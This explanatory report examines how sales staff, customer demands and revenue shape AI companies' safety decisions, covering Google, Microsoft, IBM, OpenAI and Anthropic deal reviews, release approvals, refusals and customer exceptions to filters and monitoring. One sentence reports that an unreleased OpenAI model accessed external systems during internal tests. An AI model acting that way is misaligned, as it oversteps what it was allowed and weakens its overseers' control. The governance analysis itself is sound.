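# How Sales and Customer Pressure Affect AI Companies' Safety Decisions

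## Which decisions are at stake, and who in an AI company is responsible for sales?

Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, build large AI models and sell access to them to businesses, governments and individuals. They also decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. They test it for dangerous abilities, write rules for its use and sometimes turn customers away. Each of these steps can cost money, because a test may delay a launch and a rule may lose the company a contract. People responsible for revenue therefore have a stake in safety decisions.

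A deployment decision is a decision to release, delay, restrict or withdraw an AI model or feature, or to supply it to a particular customer. Several leading companies have a safety framework, a published set of rules on the safeguards a model needs, given its capabilities, before the company may develop it further or release it. A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from a model in use, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, or limiting who has access. Commercial interests can affect six kinds of decision.

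- The release date. A company can ship a model on the planned day or hold it back for more tests. OpenAI (2025) described a period of under a year in which it was "launching new products almost every week", so it faced this choice constantly.
- Who gets access. In autumn 2026 Anthropic sold one underlying model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile by an investment research firm, Mythos went only to members of trusted programmes for cybersecurity and life-sciences work.
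- The strength of safeguards. Fable and Mythos also differed in their safeguards. A biotechnology firm whose ordinary research questions keep setting off a filter will want a looser one.
- The usage policy, which is the supplier's set of rules on what customers may do with a model. The Pentagon demanded an "all lawful purposes" clause, a contract term that lets the customer use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the usage policy says.
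- Monitoring and data storage. Abuse monitoring is the supplier's checking of prompts and outputs for signs of misuse, and it is easier with stored conversations. Some business customers want zero data retention, under which the supplier does not store their prompts and outputs. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, named "data retention issues" with Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026.
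- Whether to accept a contract at all. A police force might ask for a custom tool that matches faces, for instance. Some companies put such proposals through a deal review, an internal check for possible harm before anyone signs.

Many customer requests are for an exception rather than a change of policy. An exception allows one customer, or one class of customers, to depart from the usage policy or have a safeguard weakened.

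### The people who sell

Go-to-market staff are the people who sell and support a product. They include salespeople who negotiate contracts, account managers who look after existing customers, marketers, partnership managers who work with resellers, and engineers whom the supplier places with a customer to get the product working. A managed customer is one large or important enough to have its own account team. Unlike a person paying $20 a month, it has somebody inside the supplier whose job is to keep it content.

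Aliisa Rosenthal, then OpenAI's head of sales, told the journalist Goldman in early 2024 that her team had grown from about 15 people when she joined two years earlier to about 30 when ChatGPT launched and almost 150 by the time of the interview. She reported to the chief operating officer. Her team included a new front-line role, the account associate, who answered technical questions from companies making contact for the first time. By September 2025, according to OpenAI's account of its own sales software, the go-to-market team had tripled in less than a year. Customers were sending hundreds of product questions a week, the experts who could answer them were overloaded, and OpenAI listed "slowing deals" among the consequences. The account does not discuss safety reviews, but a sales organisation that treats slow answers as lost opportunities will probably see slow approvals the same way.

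In an ordinary software company, a salesperson has a quota, a target for the value of deals to close in a quarter or a year, and earns commission, a payment that grows with the deals. Researchers have studied this kind of volume-based pay in lending and other fields for its effect on how strictly people apply rules. Rosenthal told Goldman that OpenAI's team worked without quotas or commission, which she said "blows a lot of people's minds", and that she wanted recruits who were "not coin-operated". She also said the team's goals included driving revenue and collecting customer feedback to improve the models.

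That was almost three years ago, when the team was a fraction of its later size. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its current sales pay plan, so outsiders do not know what a salesperson at either company loses when a deal review stops a deal, or whether anyone earns a bonus for flagging a risky customer to the reviewers.

Company shares are the better documented reward. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's stock-based pay rose to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, from $286 million a year earlier. For a staff of about 5,300, that is an average of about $415,000 per person over six months, though such averages hide large differences. The shares had also been rising fast. Sacra reports that investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May.

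Commission gives a salesperson a reason to fight for a particular deal, while shares reward everyone for the growth of the whole company, including the researchers who test models and the executives who settle disputes between sales and safety. Members of a safety team with no sales targets can still profit substantially from a successful launch. They also lose money if a scandal lowers the share price, so it is less clear how shares influence their decisions than how commission influences a salesperson's.

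### Where the revenue comes from

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said that business customers and consumers now each bring in half. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report of her remarks, adds that business revenue doubled within the quarter while consumer revenue rose 20%. These figures imply that businesses' share of revenue rose from about three eighths to half in one quarter.

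Growth then stopped, at least for a while. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, the yearly total that the current pace of sales would produce, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before. It also reported that the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's internal projections. A figure of nearly $70 billion had circulated in September. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributed the gap partly to different accounting.

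Anthropic is now the larger of the two by revenue. It took in $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Rijo's summary of the filing. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $17.0 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Businesses almost certainly supply most of its revenue. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in a year supplied 74% of revenue, and very few private individuals spend that much with an AI company.

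Consumers and large businesses buy on different terms. A consumer subscribes at a listed price ($20 a month for Claude Pro) and accepts the standard rules or leaves. Large businesses sign contracts that can cover security controls and data handling, and they mostly pay by use, so their bills grow as they use the model more. Usage-based charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It takes about 417 Pro subscribers to replace one customer spending $100,000 a year, and the biggest accounts spend far more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue over those nine months. That averages roughly $1.7 billion each.

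Nolan also notes that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In those sales, the salesperson may work for another company that also sells competing models.

### Four routes from revenue to a safety decision

Commercial pressure can affect a safety decision through a deadline. Someone promises a date to a customer, a partner or an audience, and the remaining work has to be finished by then. Safety testers need a nearly finished model, so their work comes late and is the first to be shortened when the date is fixed. This can happen without anyone arguing against the tests. Financial commitments also create deadlines. By Sacra's count, Anthropic owed $69.8 billion under purchase and lease agreements in the twelve months after September 2026. Bills that large give a company a reason to start selling its next model soon, regardless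 of who runs the sales team.

A customer that wants an exception to a rule asks its account manager, for example because a filter blocks legitimate work or because its lawyers will not accept stored prompts. The account manager takes the request to the person responsible for the rule and usually mentions how much the contract is worth. That person then weighs a specific customer and a known sum against a harm that may never happen, with no one present to argue for preventing it. If the company grants the exception, other customers can ask for the same one.

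The cost of refusing a customer can influence a decision even when nobody makes a request, because managers can work it out themselves. Customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms produced 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The company warned investors that stricter enforcement might reduce revenue and growth, EconoTimes reported, but did not say when or by how much. The 5% to 7% includes breaches of commercial terms as well as misuse, and Anthropic did not predict that it would lose all of that business. Still, finance staff can see from it that enforcement costs revenue. Anthropic's legal form gives it some room to accept that loss. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance stockholders' financial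 interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of responsible AI development, but its directors decide how much weight to give each.

Product metrics are the least visible of the four routes. A product team tracks a number such as daily users, conversation length or the share of subscribers who renew, and keeps the changes that raise it. A safeguard that annoys people lowers the number, so it looks like a defect to the team, even though no salesperson or customer has asked for a change. This route probably matters most where consumers supply much of the revenue, as at OpenAI, which has 1.2 billion weekly users. Usage-based pricing can create the same pressure with business customers, because a safeguard that stops a long automated task also stops the billing.

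### Sales staff, customers and rivals

People often use "commercial pressure" to describe pressure from sales staff, customers and rival companies without distinguishing between them. Sales staff have their own pay and relationships at stake, and they may ask for concessions that the customer never requested or make a mild complaint sound like an ultimatum. Customers have their own aims, and some want stricter safeguards. The largest customers can also bypass the sales team and go directly to the chief executive. Rival companies exert pressure because customers could switch to them, and executives may respond to a rival's launch or price cut before any customer has mentioned it.

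Customer pressure, sales pay and competition usually occur together. Suppose a bank says it will move to another supplier unless the AI company stops storing its prompts. The account manager passes this on as urgent, and an executive agrees because the other supplier already offers it. To find out which factors mattered, one can imagine removing each in turn. If an account manager on a flat salary would have passed on the same message, sales pay did not cause the change. If the bank would have had no reason to leave had every supplier stored prompts, competition was a large part of the cause. The remedies differ because a company can change its own pay plan but cannot by itself change what its rivals offer.

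Customers also shift their spending between AI companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, a contract-review company, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

### What would count as evidence

To show that pressure changed a decision, a researcher first needs a record of the decision before and after, such as the dated text of a rule, a launch plan with its original test schedule, or a contract and its amendment. Without the earlier version, the researcher can't be sure the decision changed. The researcher also needs the stated reason for the change, preferably recorded at the time. An internal message written that day is stronger evidence than a public explanation a month later, because companies have reasons to present a concession as a safety improvement, and departing employees may have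 reasons to do the opposite.

The last requirement, and the hardest to meet, is a comparison case, such as a small customer who was refused the same exception, a similar model launched without a fixed date, or another company that faced the same risk without the same client. Anthropic's slower third quarter shows why timing alone is not enough. Mowshowitz listed the data-retention problem alongside users' dislike of several Claude models, a strong new model from OpenAI, and claims of a seasonal dip. If a sales manager blamed the whole slowdown on the data-retention rule, the claim would be hard to disprove, but the other possible causes would also make it hard to believe.

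Even when a case meets all three requirements, the customer who complains about a safeguard may be right. If a filter blocks cancer researchers and stops no one dangerous, their complaint gives the company information as well as pressure, and loosening the filter corrects a mistake. So it also matters whether the company reassessed the risk before it loosened the safeguard, and what it found.

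## Where do sales teams enter product and deal reviews, and what has been refused?

A salesperson is usually the first person at an AI company to hear that a customer wants something risky. Reviews of proposed deals therefore depend on sales staff to recognise the problem and report it, even though this sometimes means losing the sale. Sales managers may also take part later, by giving reviewers the facts or by sitting on the body that supervises the reviewers. Most of what outsiders know about these reviews comes from the cloud-computing businesses of Google and Microsoft, which sold AI to companies and governments for years before ChatGPT appeared.

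### Google Cloud's two reviews

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, and its cloud division then had to work out what they meant for particular products and customers. Tracy Frey, then a director of product strategy in the division, wrote in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (2020) that the division ran two separate reviews to do this.

The product review examined services that Google Cloud planned to sell to any customer, along with similar ones already on the market. Reviewers assessed the risks and benefits under each principle and debated them in live meetings. They could narrow a product's purpose, attach guidance to it, restrict its use through the terms of service, or stop it. They narrowed the purpose of face recognition, and Google Cloud built a tool for recognising celebrities instead of a general-purpose one.

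The deal review covered sales in which Google would build custom AI for one client. Frey wrote that Google reviewed these deals "well before they are signed". Refusing a deal at that stage loses only revenue the company hoped for, while refusing after signing would mean breaking a contract and giving up money the sales team had already counted.

Reviewers had already examined the standard products, so they limited deal reviews to unusual or custom uses. This saved work, but presumably a customer could buy a standard product and put it to a harmful but ordinary-looking use without ever going through a deal review. Only the usage policy and any monitoring could then prevent that use.

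Frey had tried to write an ethics checklist and concluded that it was impossible. Her reviewers relied on precedent, which she called "case law". A sales team can use earlier rulings to guess whether a new deal is likely to pass. Google did not publish every decision, so outsiders can't do the same. Frey said full disclosure would conflict with the company's privacy commitments.

Google also had a company-wide review process. According to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, any team could ask for advice, and reviewers could approve a project, reject it or propose changes. A council of senior executives made decisions that might affect several products. The decisions with the most money at stake therefore went to people who were also responsible for the company's business results.

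It is unclear how much of this survives. In a newer document, Google Cloud still mentions risk assessments of its products and of early-stage custom work for customers, but attributes them to "a large number of teams" rather than to a committee. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes prelaunch reviews of models and applications that resemble the old product review. Google revised its AI Principles in 2025, so a deal that would have failed review in 2020 might pass now.

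### The lender that Google Cloud turned down

The best documented deal review concerns a financial company that asked Google Cloud in September 2020 for help deciding whom to lend to. The company believed that AI could judge creditworthiness better than other methods. Reuters reported the details in a 2021 article, carried by NDTV and based on interviews with the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM.

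Google Cloud already worked with banks such as HSBC and Deutsche Bank, and it wanted the project as a foothold in AI credit scoring, which it expected to become a market worth billions of dollars a year.

The credit-scoring proposal went to the deal review committee, which staff called Lemonaid. It had about 20 members, including managers, social scientists and engineers. After weeks of internal discussion, they met in October and voted unanimously against the project. They objected that the system would learn from past data, so if lenders had discriminated against people of colour, it could learn to do the same.

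Lemonaid then adopted a policy that Google Cloud would skip all financial-services deals involving creditworthiness until these concerns were resolved. The committee had already rejected three similar proposals over the previous year, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender. Frey, whom Reuters calls Tracy Pizzo Frey, sat on the committee. She and her counterpart in sales had both been eager for a broader ruling.

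Reuters did not report why the sales manager wanted a ruling, but the most likely reason was to avoid wasted effort. Four times in about a year, salespeople had developed a proposal with a lender, waited for the committee and then had to tell the lender it was refused. A general rule against such deals would let them turn down the next lender at the first meeting. But a ruling could also have allowed these deals, so the sales manager's eagerness for one does not prove a preference for refusal.

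Lemonaid refused for the time being. It told the sales team that Google Cloud still aimed to develop credit-related products once research on unfair bias had caught up. The policy, which set no date, read, "Until that time, we are not in a position to deploy solutions."

Unlike most accounts of refusals, this one allows a comparison. Google gave the same answer to a credit card company, a business lender and this client, so the outcome probably did not depend on who was asking. The evidence is weaker in other ways. Pizzo Frey, a main source for the story, had taken part in the decision and worked for a company that wanted a reputation for responsible AI. The deal's value and the committee's minutes are not public. Google also gave up a market it hoped to enter, which is easier than giving up a paying client.

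Product reviews also led to refusals. In 2020 a Google-wide panel of more than a dozen top executives and engineers held back new services for reading emotions, partly because the same facial expression can convey different feelings in different cultures. Google Cloud's product committee, Iced Tea, blocked 13 planned emotions, including embarrassment and contentment, from a photo tool that had recognised joy, sorrow, anger and surprise since 2015. Reuters' account of these decisions mentions no client or salesperson. Cancelling a planned feature disappoints potential buyers, but no account manager has to turn down a particular client.

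### How a case moves through Microsoft

Microsoft has published more than Google about the path a case takes. Its Sensitive Uses programme reviews AI projects whose foreseeable use or misuse could do serious harm. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists three conditions, any one of which triggers a review:

- The system could have a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities, for example by deciding who gets healthcare first.
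- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory might.
- It could restrict human rights, as cameras that analyse crowds in public places could restrict the right to assemble.

The conditions apply both to products for everyone and to projects for a single customer, so one programme handles the cases that Google Cloud divided between two committees. Meeting a condition does not make a project forbidden. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes sensitive uses as those that staff must report for extra checks, and restricted uses as those with specific limits on development or deployment.

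Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training unit for other businesses, describes the company's review process. A seller or engineer who thinks a project meets one of the conditions enters it in a central tool. The case goes to a Responsible AI Champ, an employee who advises colleagues on the company's AI rules. The Champ gathers the facts with the project team and the Office of Responsible AI, which runs the programme, and they check whether an earlier case settles the matter. If none does, or if the case needs more expertise, the Champ takes it to a group of specialists. Microsoft's most senior executives decide the few cases that are both new and high in impact. The review ends with advice on how to reduce the risk or, sometimes, not to proceed.

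The training unit describes an older committee structure, but its main elements remain. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a central team with backgrounds in fields such as engineering, law, public policy and social science. A Sensitive Uses Panel adds specialists in human rights, privacy and security. The report does not list sales among these backgrounds.

Sales staff nevertheless take part at several stages. Microsoft trains them, among other employees, to spot sensitive uses, and account teams help establish the facts. Some Champs come from "field teams", Microsoft's term for staff who work with customers. According to another Microsoft training unit, leadership teams nominate the Champs, who do the work on top of full-time jobs and focus on "informing decision-makers, instead of policing". A Champ in a sales division may therefore have a manager whose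 results depend on the deal under review. But that Champ probably also knows the customer's plans better than anyone in the central office.

The Responsible AI Council sits at the top of the programme and meets every quarter under Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Its members are corporate vice presidents from all parts of the business, including sales, and each is accountable for making their own division follow the rules. Microsoft describes the Council's work as oversight of the programme and does not mention votes on individual deals, so a sales vice president there probably has more influence over how the rules work in general than over whether a particular police force gets Microsoft's software.

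Some rules apply to sales staff before any customer makes a request, so a seller who follows them has nothing to negotiate. When the European Union prohibited uses of AI such as social scoring, Microsoft wrote guidance telling its marketing and sales teams not to sell general-purpose tools for those purposes. It also changed its contract terms to forbid those uses.

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 cases from July 2025 to June 2026, about a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has processed since 2019. Nearly 30% of the year's cases, or roughly 130, were custom solutions for customers, including about 27 in healthcare and life sciences and 13 in financial services. These cases show that employees who build for paying customers do report some of their projects. Microsoft has not published its total number of custom AI projects, so it is unknown how many cases they fail to report.

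Microsoft also put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through a broader check in the same year. Employees answer a few factual questions about what they want to release, and an automated system then assigns the requirements. Microsoft has added quality controls, which are needed because the people describing a product's risks are the ones who want to launch it.

Reviews usually appear to result in a list of conditions. Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report, went through a Sensitive Uses review because it supports medical decisions. Microsoft released it switched off by default, and a radiologist has to approve each draft before it enters a patient's record. Conditions like these make a product slightly less convenient but still allow the sales team to sell it.

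### Who approves a new model

Releasing a new model affects every customer, not just the one in a deal review, and companies reserve that decision for a smaller group. OpenAI's rules are in its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's equivalent is the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, last updated in July 2026. Google's progress report contains a shorter account of Google DeepMind, the unit that develops Google's main models.

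| Company | Who assesses the risk | Who has the final say | Is a commercial officer among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders | "OpenAI Leadership" | OpenAI does not list who takes part in each decision |
| Anthropic | Internal subject-matter experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Neither holds a sales post, but the chief executive also answers for revenue |
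| Google DeepMind | Expert reviewers | DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Google does not name the forum's members |

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety advisory group can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, but leadership can reject its recommendation. OpenAI (2025) adds that a board committee formed in May 2024 oversees major releases. Its members could therefore notice if executives overruled the safety group, but the public may not find out. These arrangements may change, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal tests.

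At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment plans can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors. If the argument that other companies' models already impose similar risks, so Anthropic's adds comparatively little, plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Requiring their approval is sensible because a company that feared losing customers to a rival would find this argument attractive.

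The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. This review is similar to Google Cloud's deal review but much narrower, because the policy deals with catastrophic risks, such as weapons and AI systems that escape human control. A lender's credit-scoring project would probably raise no objection under it.

The people who make release decisions usually own shares in the company, so revenue can influence a decision even when the head of sales has no part in it. Anthropic recognises this problem when it chooses outside reviewers for its risk reports. It requires that neither the reviewers nor the people above them in their organisations have a financial interest in the company, although its own chief executive, a co-founder, has a large one.

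### What IBM, Microsoft and Anthropic turned down

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt its face-recognition technology to spot fevers and face coverings. The request went to IBM's AI ethics board of about 20 department leaders. Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy officer and a co-chair of the board, told Reuters that the board declined. It decided that manual checks would be sufficient and less intrusive, because nobody would keep photographs for an AI database. IBM later stopped offering its face-recognition service, so it would soon have lost this business anyway.

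Microsoft's best known refusals also involved facial recognition. In 2019 Smith told a conference at Stanford University that the company had turned down a California police agency, according to VOA's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software*. The agency wanted the technology in patrol cars and body cameras so that officers could check the face of anyone they stopped against a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that the software's higher error rates for women and minorities would lead the police to hold innocent people for questioning. It also refused to put the software on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House, a non-profit that rates political rights, classed as not free. But it agreed to supply an American prison, because it thought the setting was limited enough and the technology would improve safety there.

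Microsoft's training unit describes the review of what is probably the same police case. A law enforcement agency wanted face recognition for traffic stops, for prison check-in and for checking prisoners' identities as they moved around the building. An employee submitted all three uses, and the account teams and the customer helped to assess the risks. The specialists ruled on each use separately. They would not support the traffic stops, but they allowed a trial of the prison uses on condition that humans kept control and the customer trained its staff. If this is the same case, the two accounts end differently. Smith recalled telling the agency that "this technology is not your answer", but in the training unit, Microsoft explained the issues and the customer "decided not to pursue that scenario". One could therefore reasonably count the case as a refusal or not.

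When Smith gave his speech, Microsoft had not ruled out selling face recognition to police in general. In June 2020, Smith said the company would not sell the technology to American police departments until the country had a national law. Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*, noted that Amazon had acted only a day earlier. Competition usually pushes companies to accept business, but here it may have pushed Microsoft to refuse it. With IBM and Amazon out of the market, police had fewer suppliers, and Microsoft would have stood out if it had stayed. Mass protests against police violence were under way in the United States that month, so we cannot tell from the timing how much the rivals' decisions mattered.

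Synthetic voices were a harder case. Microsoft had developed software that could copy a person's voice from a short sample, which could restore speech to people with impairments but could also produce fake recordings of politicians. The Sensitive Uses panel debated it for more than two years and consulted Smith before Microsoft released it fully in February 2021. Customers could have it only if Microsoft verified that the person being copied had consented. A team that included Responsible AI Champs also had to approve each purchase, which made deal review a permanent part of selling the product. Microsoft delayed and restricted the sale but did not refuse it, although people sometimes describe this as a refusal.

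Anthropic gave up existing customers. In September 2025 it announced it would no longer serve companies more than 50% owned by businesses from China or other countries where it does not sell, wherever those companies operate. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $200 million would have been about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

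That is a larger stated cost than for any of the earlier refusals, but it is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company did not publish the list of accounts behind it. Anthropic gave national security as its main reason, but it also objected that such companies could use Claude to develop their own AI and compete with American firms. The rule was therefore partly a commercial decision, and not all of the lost revenue was a sacrifice for safety.

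### How much the published refusals prove

Nearly all of these accounts came from the companies themselves. Executives described the lending, fever and voice decisions in interviews with Reuters, and Smith announced the police refusal at a conference. Face recognition and biased lending were already controversial, so a company could expect some credit for saying no. Executives have much less reason to describe a deal that reviewers disliked but the company signed anyway. Most customers don't want to reveal that a supplier found their project unethical, but sometimes a customer does make a dispute public, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused its terms in 2026. Staff protests have exposed other disputes.

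Outsiders also can't check much about these refusals. Microsoft declined to name the customers it turned down in 2019, and Reuters' report doesn't name Google's lender or IBM's client. Without names, outsiders can't ask those customers what they requested, how hard they pressed, or whether they later bought the same thing from another supplier.

Microsoft's annual counts don't show how many projects it refused, because they cover submissions but not results. If the company had turned down 1% of its 1,900 cases since 2019, that would be 19 projects in about seven years. At 20%, it would be 380. The published figures are consistent with either. The products whose reviews Microsoft has described in detail include a voice feature for its Copilot assistant, a health service, an agent that sends emails for office workers, and Smart Impression. These all reached users, but Microsoft chose those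 examples too.

Even if the refusal rate were known, a low rate could mean that the reviewers are lenient. It could equally mean that sellers know the precedents and drop bad deals before submitting them, as Google Cloud's salespeople could do with lenders after October 2020. Comparing how reviewers treated small and large customers with the same request would be more informative, but no company has published enough for that.

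A more basic problem is that none of these accounts describes a disagreement between sales staff and reviewers. In the lending case, the only one that mentions a sales manager, sales and the reviewers wanted the same thing. Reuters mentions no salesperson who argued for the fever-detection contract, and Smith mentioned none who argued for the police cameras, though such people may have existed. These accounts show that a committee can stop a prospective deal when nobody is known to have argued for it. They do not show how the same committee would treat an existing customer worth hundreds of millions of dollars if an account manager and a senior executive were both asking for approval.

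Most of the detailed cases date from 2019 to 2021, when AI services were a small part of these companies' business. Refusing a face recognition trial in 2020 meant giving up little revenue compared with refusing one of the largest buyers of a leading model today.

Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters at the time that truly independent and transparent ethics committees could be better than any other solution, but he thought them unrealistic and favoured external oversight. Bill Foster, a US congressman, thought that companies asked to give up profits for social goals would point to their shareholders and competitors, and he wanted laws that bound every supplier equally. The companies replied that they welcomed clear regulation and had a financial interest in acting responsibly. The claim about financial interest is plausible when a controversy reaches the newspapers,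 but weaker when only the company and its customer know about a harmful project.

Google and Microsoft could fairly easily settle part of the argument by publishing yearly totals of the deals that reviewers approved, approved with conditions or rejected, and of those that customers withdrew. Frey's privacy objection applies to individual clients, so it would not rule out publishing totals. Microsoft already counts the submissions and sorts them by industry.

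## How do customers get exceptions from usage rules and safeguards?

Deal reviews take place before a customer signs. Customers usually ask for an exception later, when they are already using a model and keep running into a rule or a filter. Suppliers grant four main kinds:

- A changed usage policy. The supplier signs a contract that lets one customer do something the public policy forbids. Anthropic's policy mentions such contracts only for governments.
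- Weaker content filters. The customer applies on a form, and the supplier partly or fully turns off the filters for subjects such as violence and self-harm.
- Reduced abuse monitoring. The supplier stops storing flagged conversations for its staff to read. Microsoft wants an application for this, while Google includes it in some contracts.
- Verified access. The supplier checks who a user is and what work they do, then lets the model help with tasks in cybersecurity or biology that it would refuse a stranger.

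### Applying to Microsoft

Microsoft sells models from OpenAI and other developers through Azure, its cloud service. Any Azure customer can adjust how severe content must be before a filter blocks it. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off, even partly, which the company calls "modified guardrails". They also need approval to change abuse monitoring. Only customers and partners who have an account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply, and they must also meet other requirements.

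Modified monitoring is the bigger concession, because it limits what Microsoft can find out afterwards. Normally, when the monitoring software detects a possible problem, it may select a sample of the customer's conversations for review. An AI model usually reviews the sample first, and authorised employees can then read the flagged conversations, which Microsoft stores for that purpose. Once Microsoft approves a customer for modified monitoring, it stops storing that customer's conversations for review, and no employee reads them. Automated review may continue, but only while the system processes a prompt or answer. If automated review detects severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the account or ask the customer to accept human review again.

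Customers apply through a web form. According to Microsoft's FAQ, they must use a work email address and choose their intended use from a list, and an approval covers only that use. Microsoft aims to reply within five to ten business days, but some applicants wait longer. In *Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application*, a post on Microsoft's public help forum, 坂井 (2025) described applying for modified monitoring on 14 May 2025. The "Cognitive Services Gating Team" promised by email to review the application in about ten business days. By 3 June the applicant had heard nothing more, even after sending a follow-up email.

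Another applicant did get a decision. In *Azure OpenAI API*, Bell (2026) wrote on the same forum in April 2026 on behalf of a startup that had already set its filters to block only high-risk content. A filter still blocked one of its prompts. The team could find nothing dangerous in the prompt and removed everything that anyone might misread, but the filter blocked it again. Three days later Bell reported that Microsoft had rejected the startup's application for modified guardrails. The stated reason was "Unmanaged", and Microsoft added that it was not accepting applications for managed status either. Bell wrote that the product "intrinsically needs to process sensitive data" and that the startup had been building it for a year. The refusal, as Bell quoted it, did not address the risks of the product or the prompt.

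Microsoft had been refusing exceptions to "unmanaged" customers for years. Rahimi (2023), in *Data Science*, reported that it refused a financial technology company on this ground in July 2023, and that neither a support ticket nor conversations with sales experts produced an explanation. Hussein (2025), in *Managed customers*, received the same refusal despite belonging to Microsoft's programme for startups and believing that the company had a customer manager at Microsoft. The model was taking about 50 seconds to begin an answer, and Hussein had applied in the hope that it would respond faster without the filters, not because of false alarms.

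These posts give only the applicants' side, and people whose applications succeed have little reason to write to a help forum. But the posts do show that Microsoft sometimes refuses an application solely because of the applicant's account status.

### Does an account team show trust or commercial value?

The Microsoft employee who answered Rahimi thought the restriction existed because changing the filters increases the risk of misuse. Managed customers, the employee said, are on Microsoft's Managed Account List, and each should have a named owner inside the company. This might matter because someone at Microsoft then knows what the customer does, can ask about a strange pattern of use, and can find the people responsible. Microsoft has no such contact for an anonymous buyer with a stolen credit card. It especially needs this knowledge when it approves modified monitoring, because its staff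 can no longer read the conversations.

In at least some cases, Microsoft also considers more than account status. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, asked for an exception for software that writes up psychiatrists' notes. A Microsoft moderator replied that the company generally looks for verified logins for clinicians, audit records, patient consent and a signed health-privacy agreement. These are reasonable tests of whether a customer will handle unfiltered text safely.

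However, companies assign account teams to customers they expect to bring in substantial revenue. A different moderator advised 坂井 to contact the sales team to become a managed customer, which is strange advice if the status certifies good conduct. The advice also conflicts with Microsoft's published position that it does not accept requests for managed status. A small company therefore can't earn the status by proving that it is careful, and can only submit the form and hope that Microsoft offers it a place in an eligible programme.

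Account status is most likely a commercial category that Microsoft uses as a substitute for investigating every small applicant. Large firms with contracts and reputations to protect are probably safer on average, but the requirement will shut out some harmless startups, and a large customer can have careless employees. Neither moderator's explanation is conclusive, since both came from support staff and the one about misuse began with "I believe". Better evidence would be the share of managed customers that Microsoft refuses because of what they plan to do, which it has not published. A high share would indicate that the review after the status check is a serious one.

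### Checking the person instead of the account

Anthropic's programmes show that a supplier can vet customers who have no account team. By May 2025 Anthropic was exempting some users from its biology classifiers, which automatically block dangerous requests. Its staff vetted these users by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate and complied with company policies, and how well it protected information.

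Anthropic later built a larger scheme, the *Cyber Verification Program*, for security professionals, whose work can look like an attack. Penetration testers, for example, break into a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. The program has had three levels of access since October 2026.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
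| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual proves their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. A small testing firm without industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent test report, work contract or client reference. For the highest level, Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth with the US government. Applicants need a paid plan, and the upper two levels are open only to Enterprise customers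 and those who connect their own software to Claude, but none of the listed evidence concerns how much the customer spends.

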